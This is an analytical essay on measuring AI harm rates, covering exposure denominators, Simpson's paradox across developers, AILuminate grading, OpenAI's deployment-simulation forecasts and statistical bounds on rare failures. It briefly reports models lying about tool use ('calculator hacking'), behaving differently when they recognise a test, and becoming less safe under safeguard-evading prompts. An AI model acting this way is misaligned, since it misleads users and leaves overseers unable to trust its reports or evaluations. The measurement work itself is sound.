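In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Michael Santoro (2026) argues that missing exposure data are the biggest unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He calls any count without a denominator "uninterpretable" because a rising count can have several causes. That is too strong, because a count of people harmed still shows how many need help, even if it can't show whether the technology is getting safer.

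Knowing that a technology is widespread doesn't provide a denominator for its harm rate. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but a regulator would need the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose. He treats driverless cars as the one area where the problem has largely been solved, because companies and regulators can count miles. The driverless car data are less complete than he suggests, since the federal crash reports that Lin, Guo and colleagues examined don't include the miles driven.

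Santoro proposes three possible units for healthcare, his hardest case. The smallest is the *model inference*, which is any prediction, risk score or warning a system produces, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. The largest is the *patient encounter*, which is any visit or stay during which an AI system was active.

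Suppose a hospital recorded 10 injuries in a month when AI played some part in 5,000 patient encounters. The AI systems made 1 million inferences, and clinicians responded to 20,000 recommendations.

| Unit | Number in the month | Injuries per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounter | 5,000 | 2 |
| AI-assisted decision | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Model inference | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

A supplier could lower its injury rate per inference without making anyone safer. If its software recalculated every patient's risk score twice as often, the number of inferences would roughly double and the rate would halve, but the same ten patients would be injured. The number of patient encounters is harder to inflate and easier to estimate from existing records, but counting encounters gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that decided the treatment. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted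 decisions if electronic health records flagged them consistently, which most don't yet do.

The decision seems the best of the three units for judging the advice clinicians receive, because it counts the occasions on which AI could have changed a patient's care. It would miss cases where a system failed to give a needed warning, since there would be no recommendation to count. A rate per decision also can't establish that AI caused the injuries. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians didn't use AI.

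### Building a denominator from public data

The framework by Mengesha and colleagues is an attempt to estimate exposure when no company has published it. Santoro advised the project behind the framework, so Santoro and Mengesha's group are not independent sources.

An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The self-harm estimates, for example, cover US users' conversations with chatbots in each calendar year.

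The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using direct measurement where possible, then a combination of partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst assigns the result the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

The last step compares two periods. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. Trends that are too uncertain or too flat are "unclassifiable". Two of the paper's other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, fell into this category. In both, attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attempts go unreported.

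For self-harm, the researchers had to combine partial sources. They started with published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of these users were in the United States. To estimate weekly US users of all chatbots, the researchers divided ChatGPT's US users by its share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%. The estimate rose from 34 million to 243 million over the period. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% to each week's users and added up the results to get the 4 million for 2024 and the 12 million for 2025.

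Mengesha and colleagues call these conversations, but they actually calculate user-weeks. Someone who discussed suicide with a chatbot five times in one week counts once, and someone who did so once a week for ten weeks counts ten times. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also apply the 0.15% figure, which is from October 2025, to both years, so the threefold rise in exposure comes entirely from the growth in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure grew faster than estimated.

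The harm estimates multiply exposure by the share of conversations that chatbots handled badly. They use shares of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's published results. The resulting totals are 2.4 million and 4 million.

The 2025 rate of about 33% is an average over these three periods, and no month had a rate near it. The yearly totals also don't show that weekly harm changed direction sharply. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users was 51,000 people a week, and 60% of that is about 31,000. In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million users was 365,000 people a week, and 8% of that is about 29,000. On the researchers' assumptions, weekly harm was slightly lower at the end of the two years than at the beginning, even though the 2025 total was 1.7 times the 2024 total. Most of the harm in 2025 came before August.

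The researchers allowed for error by giving each estimate a range. For harm, they assumed the true value was very likely between half and twice the estimate, and for exposure they used a factor of 1.5. Simulations with these ranges gave the 58.6% weight for "mitigating", with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". Both factors are their own rough judgements, and the factor of two for harm looks too small given where the 60% comes from.

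### Can test failures stand in for failures in use?

The shares of 60%, 20% and 8% come from tests that OpenAI made difficult on purpose by choosing examples likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning the messages people actually send. Journalists have also treated failure rates on these tests as failure rates in actual use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines "9% of the time", although the 9% is the failure share on one of these tests.

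Different tests of the same models give different failure rates. On the self-harm test in OpenAI's October announcement, the August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time and the October version 9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests of those versions, on which failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%. We have no reason to think that any one of the three August rates is closer than the others to the rate in ordinary conversations.

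If chatbots failed in 6% of ordinary conversations about suicide in 2024 instead of 60%, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations that year, far below the researchers' lower bound of 1.2 million. OpenAI also counts any response that does "not fully comply" with its standards, which may include some that discourage self-harm but fall short in another way. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. However, counting at most one failure per user per week could make the estimates too low. A person who had five conversations in a week, each with an 8% chance of failure, would have a 34% chance of at least one failure if the failures were independent.

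The trend is more reliable than the totals. If the tests exaggerated failures by the same factor throughout, both years' totals would be too high, but the 1.7-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 would remain. The published totals imply that between about 2.4 million and 3.5 million of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place from January to July. The 2025 total would therefore have roughly matched or exceeded the 2024 total even if all failures had stopped in August, provided the failure share had held steady until then.

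It is harder to establish how far the *rate* fell, because improvement on a hard test may not match improvement in use. OpenAI reports both kinds of improvement for the change from the August model to the October one.

| Area | Test failures, August | Test failures, October | Fall on the test | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
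| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For self-harm, the reduction in the test is close to the reduction in use, which supports the last step in the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, from 20% to 8%. In the other two areas, the test showed a larger improvement than there was in use. OpenAI gives no figure in use for the biggest step in the estimate, from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, while a fall from 60% to 8% would be a reduction of 87%. The harm rate probably fell, but the clinicians' result suggests a smaller fall than the tests do.

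To report that ChatGPT fell short 65% less often in real conversations about self-harm, OpenAI must have estimated the failure rate in those conversations before and after the change. If OpenAI published either rate, outsiders would no longer have to substitute one from the tests.

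## How the mix of queries changes a harm rate

Even a failure rate from real use depends on what people ask as well as on the model. A system's *crude rate* is its total number of harmful outputs divided by its total number of queries, and every rate so far for Developers A and B is a crude rate. A company whose users often ask about suicide or weapons can have a higher crude rate than a competitor whose users mostly want help with spreadsheets, even if the first company's model handles every kind of question better.

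### Safer on both types, worse overall

Suppose every query is either ordinary or sensitive. Sensitive queries make up 1% of A's traffic and 10% of B's. A company's *traffic mix* is the share of each type in its traffic.

| | A: share of queries | A: harmful outputs per million | B: share of queries | B: harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 | 90% | 0.5 |
| Sensitive | 1% | 101 | 10% | 95.5 |
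| All queries | 100% | 2 | 100% | 10 |

A's 990 million ordinary queries a day lead to 990 harmful outputs, and its 10 million sensitive ones lead to 1,010. B's 18 million ordinary queries lead to 9, and its 2 million sensitive ones lead to 191. The daily totals are still 2,000 and 200.

B is safer on both ordinary and sensitive queries, yet its crude rate is five times A's. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happens because the crude rate averages the rates for the two query types, weighted by each type's share of queries, and B gets a larger share of sensitive queries. At both companies a sensitive query is more than 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to get a harmful answer, so the share of sensitive queries affects the crude rate much more than the small differences between the models do.

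If B received A's mix of queries, its rate would be 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 95.5 = 1.45 per million. The change in mix alone would lower B's rate by 8.55 per million, putting it 0.55 below A's.

The mix can also change within one company. If sensitive queries rose from 1% to 3% of A's traffic, A's crude rate would rise from 2 to 4 per million even if the model stayed the same.

The crude rate is still the right figure for calculating a company's daily total. A company may also be responsible for its mix of queries. If B advertised its chatbot as a companion for lonely people, it chose to attract difficult conversations, and a comparison that removes the effect of the mix also removes the effect of that choice.

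### Applying a common mix

*Direct standardisation* calculates the rate each system would have if they all received the same mix of queries. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages. The formula is

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r₁ is the system's own rate on the first type of query, w₁ is that type's share of the common mix, and the shares add up to 1. The crude rate comes from the same formula with the system's own shares as the weights.

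With a common mix of 95% ordinary and 5% sensitive queries, the results per million are:

A: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 101 = 6.00

B: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 95.5 = 5.25

B's rate is now one-eighth lower than A's. These calculated rates are useful only for comparison, because they differ from the companies' actual rates. Multiplying A's 6.00 per million by its billion daily queries, for example, would give 6,000 harmful outputs a day, three times the true number.

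The calculation requires a separate rate for each type. The crude rates of 2 and 10 alone don't show that B was safer on both types.

Standardisation also corrects only for the query types that someone has defined. Suppose "sensitive" covers both mild and severe cases, and severe cases make up half of A's sensitive queries but only a tenth of B's. A might produce 2 harmful outputs per million on mild cases and 200 on severe ones, which averages 101. B might produce 75 and 280, which averages 95.5. A would be safer on both mild and severe cases, but B would have the lower rate on sensitive queries overall, which is another instance of Simpson's paradox. Using finer types reduces this problem but leaves fewer queries of each type for estimating its rate.

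### When the choice of mix decides the ranking

With the original two query types, B has a lower standardised rate than A on any common mix. The difference is 0.5 times the ordinary share plus 5.5 times the sensitive share, which is always positive, so the choice of mix changes only the size of the gap.

That guarantee no longer holds when each system has a lower harm rate than the other on one kind of query. Suppose a new version of B still produces 0.5 harmful outputs per million ordinary queries but produces 120 per million sensitive ones.

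| Sensitive share of the common mix | A, per million | New version of B, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 5% | 6.00 | 6.48 |
| 10% | 11.00 | 12.45 |

The ranking of A and B reverses when about 2.6% of queries are sensitive. An office choosing a writing assistant might reasonably prefer B, while a student counselling service might prefer A. Anyone who wants a single ranking for everybody has to choose a mix of queries, and that choice can't be settled by calculation.

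The same thing happens with real scores. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, published results for eight models on Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark, where 1 is the best possible score. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with an average of 0.93, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90.

| Risk group | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.98 | 0.81 |
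| Content safety | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Societal | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The published averages match a plain mean of the four groups, so each group counts for 25% of the score. GPT-5 leads because of its large advantage in the first group. If content safety counted for more than half of the score and the other groups shared the rest equally, Claude would lead. At 60%, for example, Claude would score about 0.89 and GPT-5 about 0.88.

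Weights can also balance different goals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index gives refusals more weight because it covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, which gives them a weight of zero.

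Such a weight can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 92% and answers 95%. In a weighted mean, the second model scores higher if the two rates count equally (93.5 against 89.5), but the first scores higher if refusals count for 80% (95.2 against 92.6).

An index can give a trait a weight that nobody chose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. The researchers warn that benchmarks duplicate one another. If three of the five equally weighted tests in an index mainly measured strictness, strictness would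 make up most of the score.

### AILuminate, a benchmark with a fixed mix

A benchmark gives every system the same prompts, so differences in traffic can't produce Simpson's paradox between the systems it compares. But its designers choose the mix of prompts, which may not resemble anyone's real traffic.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and researchers. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, so suicide and self-harm has the same weight as defamation or intellectual property. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some of these imaginary users ask directly for something harmful, while others add a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation in the test is one prompt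 and one response.

A group of AI models then judges whether each response violates the benchmark's standard. The score is the percentage of responses that violate it, and it determines which of five grades the system gets.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than about 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's percentage |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
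| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

The reference comes from the two best-scoring systems with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues use the worse of the two scores, so both systems earn at least a Good. They do this for the overall grade and for each hazard.

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its responses and another system does so in 0.9%. The second system is graded Very Good. If better small models later lowered the reference rate to 1%, the same system would drop to Good without having changed.

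The grades can also hide very high failure rates. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a draft Chinese version of the benchmark, lists grade cut-offs for several hazards. A system could earn a Very Good for indiscriminate weapons with violations in up to 29.8% of its responses, because the reference system's rate was about 60%. The cut-off for Poor was three times the reference rate, which is more than 100%, so no system could have been graded Poor for that hazard.

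Systems with the same grade may also differ considerably. One system graded Good can have almost three times as many violating responses as another. The automatic judges add uncertainty because Ghosh and colleagues designed them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. These false flags matter less for the relative grades, because the reference system's score contains the same kind of error, but they make the percentages unreliable. For some systems, the margin of error covers more than one grade.

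Within these limits, the grades can be used to compare two systems on the same prompts, or to check whether a new version does better than the old one. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, most of them from 2024. Four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair, one is Poor, and none is Excellent. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when its developer's moderation filter screened the answers, so a grade applies to the whole system, not only the model.

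The choice of prompts still matters for newer models. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned a rating of Good or Very Good on AILuminate, but that every model tested became less safe when the prompts used tricks to get around its safeguards.

In mid-2026, MLCommons still described the safety test as version 1.0, with the same grading scale, alongside a draft test of resistance to such tricks. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists the suite as version 1.1, in English and French. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a risk label that would present benchmark results to non-specialists.

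In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter about AI agents in finance, MLCommons argues that assurance should apply to a defined setting and defined actions, and should not be a single claim that a system is "safe". This is a good reason to be cautious about a simple label, even though buyers would find one convenient. For a chatbot, a buyer could start with the 12 hazard scores and weight them according to the questions its own customers are likely to ask.

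### Averaging over prompts or over hazards

Because AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for every hazard, the average over all prompts equals the average of the 12 hazard scores. In a benchmark where some categories have more prompts than others, the two averages can rank systems differently.

Suppose a test has 9,000 prompts about fraud and 1,000 about weapons. One system fails 1% of the fraud prompts and 10% of the weapons prompts, and another fails 2% of each.

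| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 1.9% | 2% |
| Average over hazards | 5.5% | 2% |

The first system is slightly better by one average and much worse by the other. Averaging over prompts weights each hazard by the number of questions somebody happened to write about it. Averaging over hazards gives weapons the same weight as fraud, which may be sensible if a single weapons failure could do far more damage than a single fraud failure. Neither average estimates how often the system fails in use, because neither set of weights comes from real traffic.

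### From a benchmark rate to real traffic

Suppose A's system was rated Excellent on AILuminate, with exactly 0.1% of its responses violating the benchmark's standard. Multiplying 0.1% by A's billion daily queries gives a million harmful outputs a day, 500 times the real number. This estimate is too high because every AILuminate prompt is designed to elicit something harmful, while nearly all of A's users ask ordinary questions.

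The forecast would require knowing how many real queries resembled the benchmark's prompts and what share each hazard made up. It would still leave out harm that develops over a long conversation or follows from an innocent question.

The gap varies widely between types of harm in OpenAI's data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failures in ordinary ChatGPT use with failures on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The figures below are for GPT-5.4.

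| Type of harmful output | Failures on the test | Per 100,000 replies in use | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single conversion factor could turn these test results into real rates, because the order of the two failures is reversed in use. Violent content was the more common failure on the test, but sexual content was eight times as common as violent content in use.

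Converting each category separately works better. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to estimate how test results related to real rates in each of nine categories, then applied those relationships to GPT-5.4. Seven of the nine estimates were within a factor of about two, but the other two were far too low. The estimate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4, and the estimate for extremism was 0.1 when the real rate was 4.6. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test in either of these categories. Only a company with records of how its earlier models behaved in use could make these estimates.

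The rates in use also give a rough check on the failure shares for conversations about suicide. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers involving self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies. If 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025, and all the unsafe answers were to those messages, then about 11% of the replies to them were unsafe. The two figures cover different groups of users and may use different standards, so the true share could be well above or below 11%. But 11% is much closer to the results of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 than to the 60% that Mengesha and colleagues used for earlier models.

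### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to predict, before releasing a new model, how often it would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, uses conversations that people have had with an older model. The researchers pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

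This is a form of standardisation, with the older model's traffic as the common mix. Both models answer the same messages, so nobody has to divide the queries into types.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving forbidden content and 9 involving conduct such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools.

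Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three model releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some categories are far more common than others, the correlation can be high even when individual forecasts are off by a factor of several. For GPT-5.4, actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

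Deployment simulation predicted whether a problem would become more or less common better than the challenging prompts did. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

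For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared their deployment simulation forecasts with a prediction that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. The researchers recorded their predictions in advance, then improved the method after the model's release but before looking at how the model had behaved in use.

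The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had looked something up. Deployment simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a much smaller error.

### How much of the error came from the traffic

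A forecast can be wrong because the older model's users asked different questions, or because the test environment differed from the real product, for example in how the model's tools worked. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replaying its own | Difference in traffic |
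| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Difference between the test environment and the product |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Full error of the forecast |

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the environment and from older traffic can also partly cancel out. If the environment halved a rate and the older traffic raised it by half, the forecast would be only 25% too low.

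Traffic may still matter a lot when comparing companies. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, released within a few months of each other to many of the same users, whereas A and B have shares of sensitive queries that differ by a factor of ten.

Even within one product, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model arrived. The largest changes, however, came between models. OpenAI also revised the models' standing instructions during this period, so changes in the questions people asked don't explain all of the weekly variation. A company that compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could still easily mistake a change in traffic for an improvement in safety.

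Real conversations also look less like tests to a model than artificial prompts do. When the researchers asked a model to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the prompts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and then even a benchmark with a realistic mix of queries would give the wrong rates. On three measures of this awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

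Reproducing tools is harder, since a coding agent may read files or contact other services hundreds of times in one task. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, a model trying to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

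OpenAI still uses its traditional tests. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) includes deployment simulation among several methods, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for severe problems that occur very rarely.

### One public mix for several developers

Companies rarely share their users' conversations with competitors or outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers had three GPT-5 models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

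The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

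An independent tester could compare A's and B's harm rates without either company's logs by having their models continue the same WildChat conversations. On the evidence so far, this method could detect a large difference but not one as small as 6.00 versus 5.25. At those rates, each company's models would also be expected to produce less than one harmful output in 100,000 conversations.

WildChat has weaknesses as a common mix of queries. The conversations are old, and people who knew their chats would become public may have avoided private subjects. The earlier replies in each conversation came from OpenAI's models, which could make the test more natural for a newer OpenAI model than for a competitor's. Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models equally well, and they encourage those companies to find out.

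Their accuracy figures measure how well WildChat predicts rates in ChatGPT's own traffic, but a fair comparison of A and B doesn't have to predict either company's crude rate. On the 95-to-5 mix, B's standardised rate is 5.25, about half its actual rate of 10, and A's is 6.00, three times its actual rate of 2. The comparison still correctly shows that B is the safer model on the same questions. Testing WildChat for this purpose would require rates by type of query from at least two developers, to see whether a comparison based on the public conversations ranks their models correctly.

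## From a test sample to a deployment total

Even a fair comparison on the same questions requires a test large enough to produce some failures. The worst failures may be so rare that no test of practical size would include one, yet a company that answers a billion queries a day could produce one every day.

### Expected count, chance of a failure and worst query

Suppose A and B can both produce a second, far more serious kind of harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon. Each query at either company has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. Let p be that chance and n the number of queries in a day.

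The *expected count* is n × p, the average number of failures a day. It is 1 for A and 0.02 for B, which means one failure every 50 days at B. The *chance of at least one failure* is

1 − (1 − p)^n

provided that the queries fail independently of one another.

| | Queries per day | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
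| Developer B | 20,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| A and B together | 1,020,000,000 | 1.02 | 63.9% |
| Two copies of A | 2,000,000,000 | 2 | 86.5% |

The expected count is extensive, but the chance of at least one failure is neither extensive nor intensive. A second copy of A raises that chance from 63.2% to 86.5%. The chance can't double to 126%, because no probability exceeds 100%.

When n × p is small, the expected count and the chance of at least one harmful output are almost equal, as they are for B. As n × p approaches 1, the expected count is no longer a good approximation of that chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and set the chance of at least one harmful output approximately equal to 1. The expected count is 1, but the chance is about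 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful output, and some of the others would have several.

The comparison also depends on the period. Over a year, B would expect 7.3 failures and have a 99.9% chance of at least one. A's chance would be practically 100%, so the two companies would look the same when compared by their chance of at least one failure, even though A would expect 50 times as many failures.

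Suppose a regulator limited each company to a 2% chance of such a failure per day. B would pass, but A would have to reduce its failure rate to one in 50 billion. If A instead split into 50 companies of B's size, all running the same model, each would pass, but the chance of at least one failure among them would still be 63%. Limiting each company's chance of failure is therefore a poor way to control the total risk.

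The third quantity is the highest failure probability among the n queries. Queries can differ widely in risk and still average one in a billion. For example, that is the average if one query in a million has a 0.05% chance of producing the failure, one in 100 million has a 5% chance, and the rest have none. A receives about ten of the 5% queries a day, so its highest probability is almost always 5%. B receives one only every five days on average, so on most days its highest probability is 0.05%. A's riskiest query of the day is therefore usually 100 times as risky as B's, even though the models and the mix of queries are identical.

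This quantity doesn't add either. The highest probability for A and B together is whichever of their two figures is larger.

### What a clean test rules out

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

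Suppose A tests its model on 10,000 queries drawn at random from its real traffic and finds no harmful outputs of any kind. The upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. At a billion queries a day, A could expect up to 300,000 harmful outputs a day. With the same test result, B could expect up to 6,000 a day.

With 10,000 tests each, A would get a clean result 98% of the time at its true rate of 2 per million, and B about 90% of the time at its rate of 10 per million. Both companies could therefore usually announce a perfect score, and nobody could tell from the tests that B's rate was five times A's.

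A useful bound on the one-in-a-billion failure would require about 3 billion tests with no failures, which is equivalent to three days of A's traffic or 150 days of B's.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero when no harmful output appears. A clean test is therefore compatible with a model that never fails. For a two-sided 95% range, the upper bound rises slightly, to about 3.7/n.

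Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to published safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight tests Kaur examined, the bound is 1 in 701.

Kaur argues that such tests are still worth running. To rule out a 1% failure rate with less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, 299 clean tests are enough. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 29,956. A clean result on a much smaller test should hardly change what a reasonable person believes about rare failures. For example, someone who thought rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, and then saw 520 clean results, should lower the probability of the higher rate only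 from 50% to about 43%.

Comparing two models takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that each model must be tested on about 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A similar calculation for A and B, with failure rates of 2 and 10 per million, gives roughly 1.2 million queries each.

These bounds apply only to queries like the ones in the test. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

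Tests on real conversations solve that problem, but they can still be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a deployment simulation of 1 million.

### Forecasting failures that the test missed

A single pass-or-fail test will rarely distinguish a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 from one that always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour in question. It then uses the highest values in a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment.

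They forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each of the n queries receives one response.

Aggregate risk extends the earlier formula to queries with different probabilities:

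1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response, can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a harmful response, the worst-query risk would be only 0.005%, but the aggregate risk would be over 99%.

The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The method writes each probability as a power of ten and assumes that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

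| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

A developer who looked only at the 1,000 test responses would probably have seen no failures. The forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger would probably include a query that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

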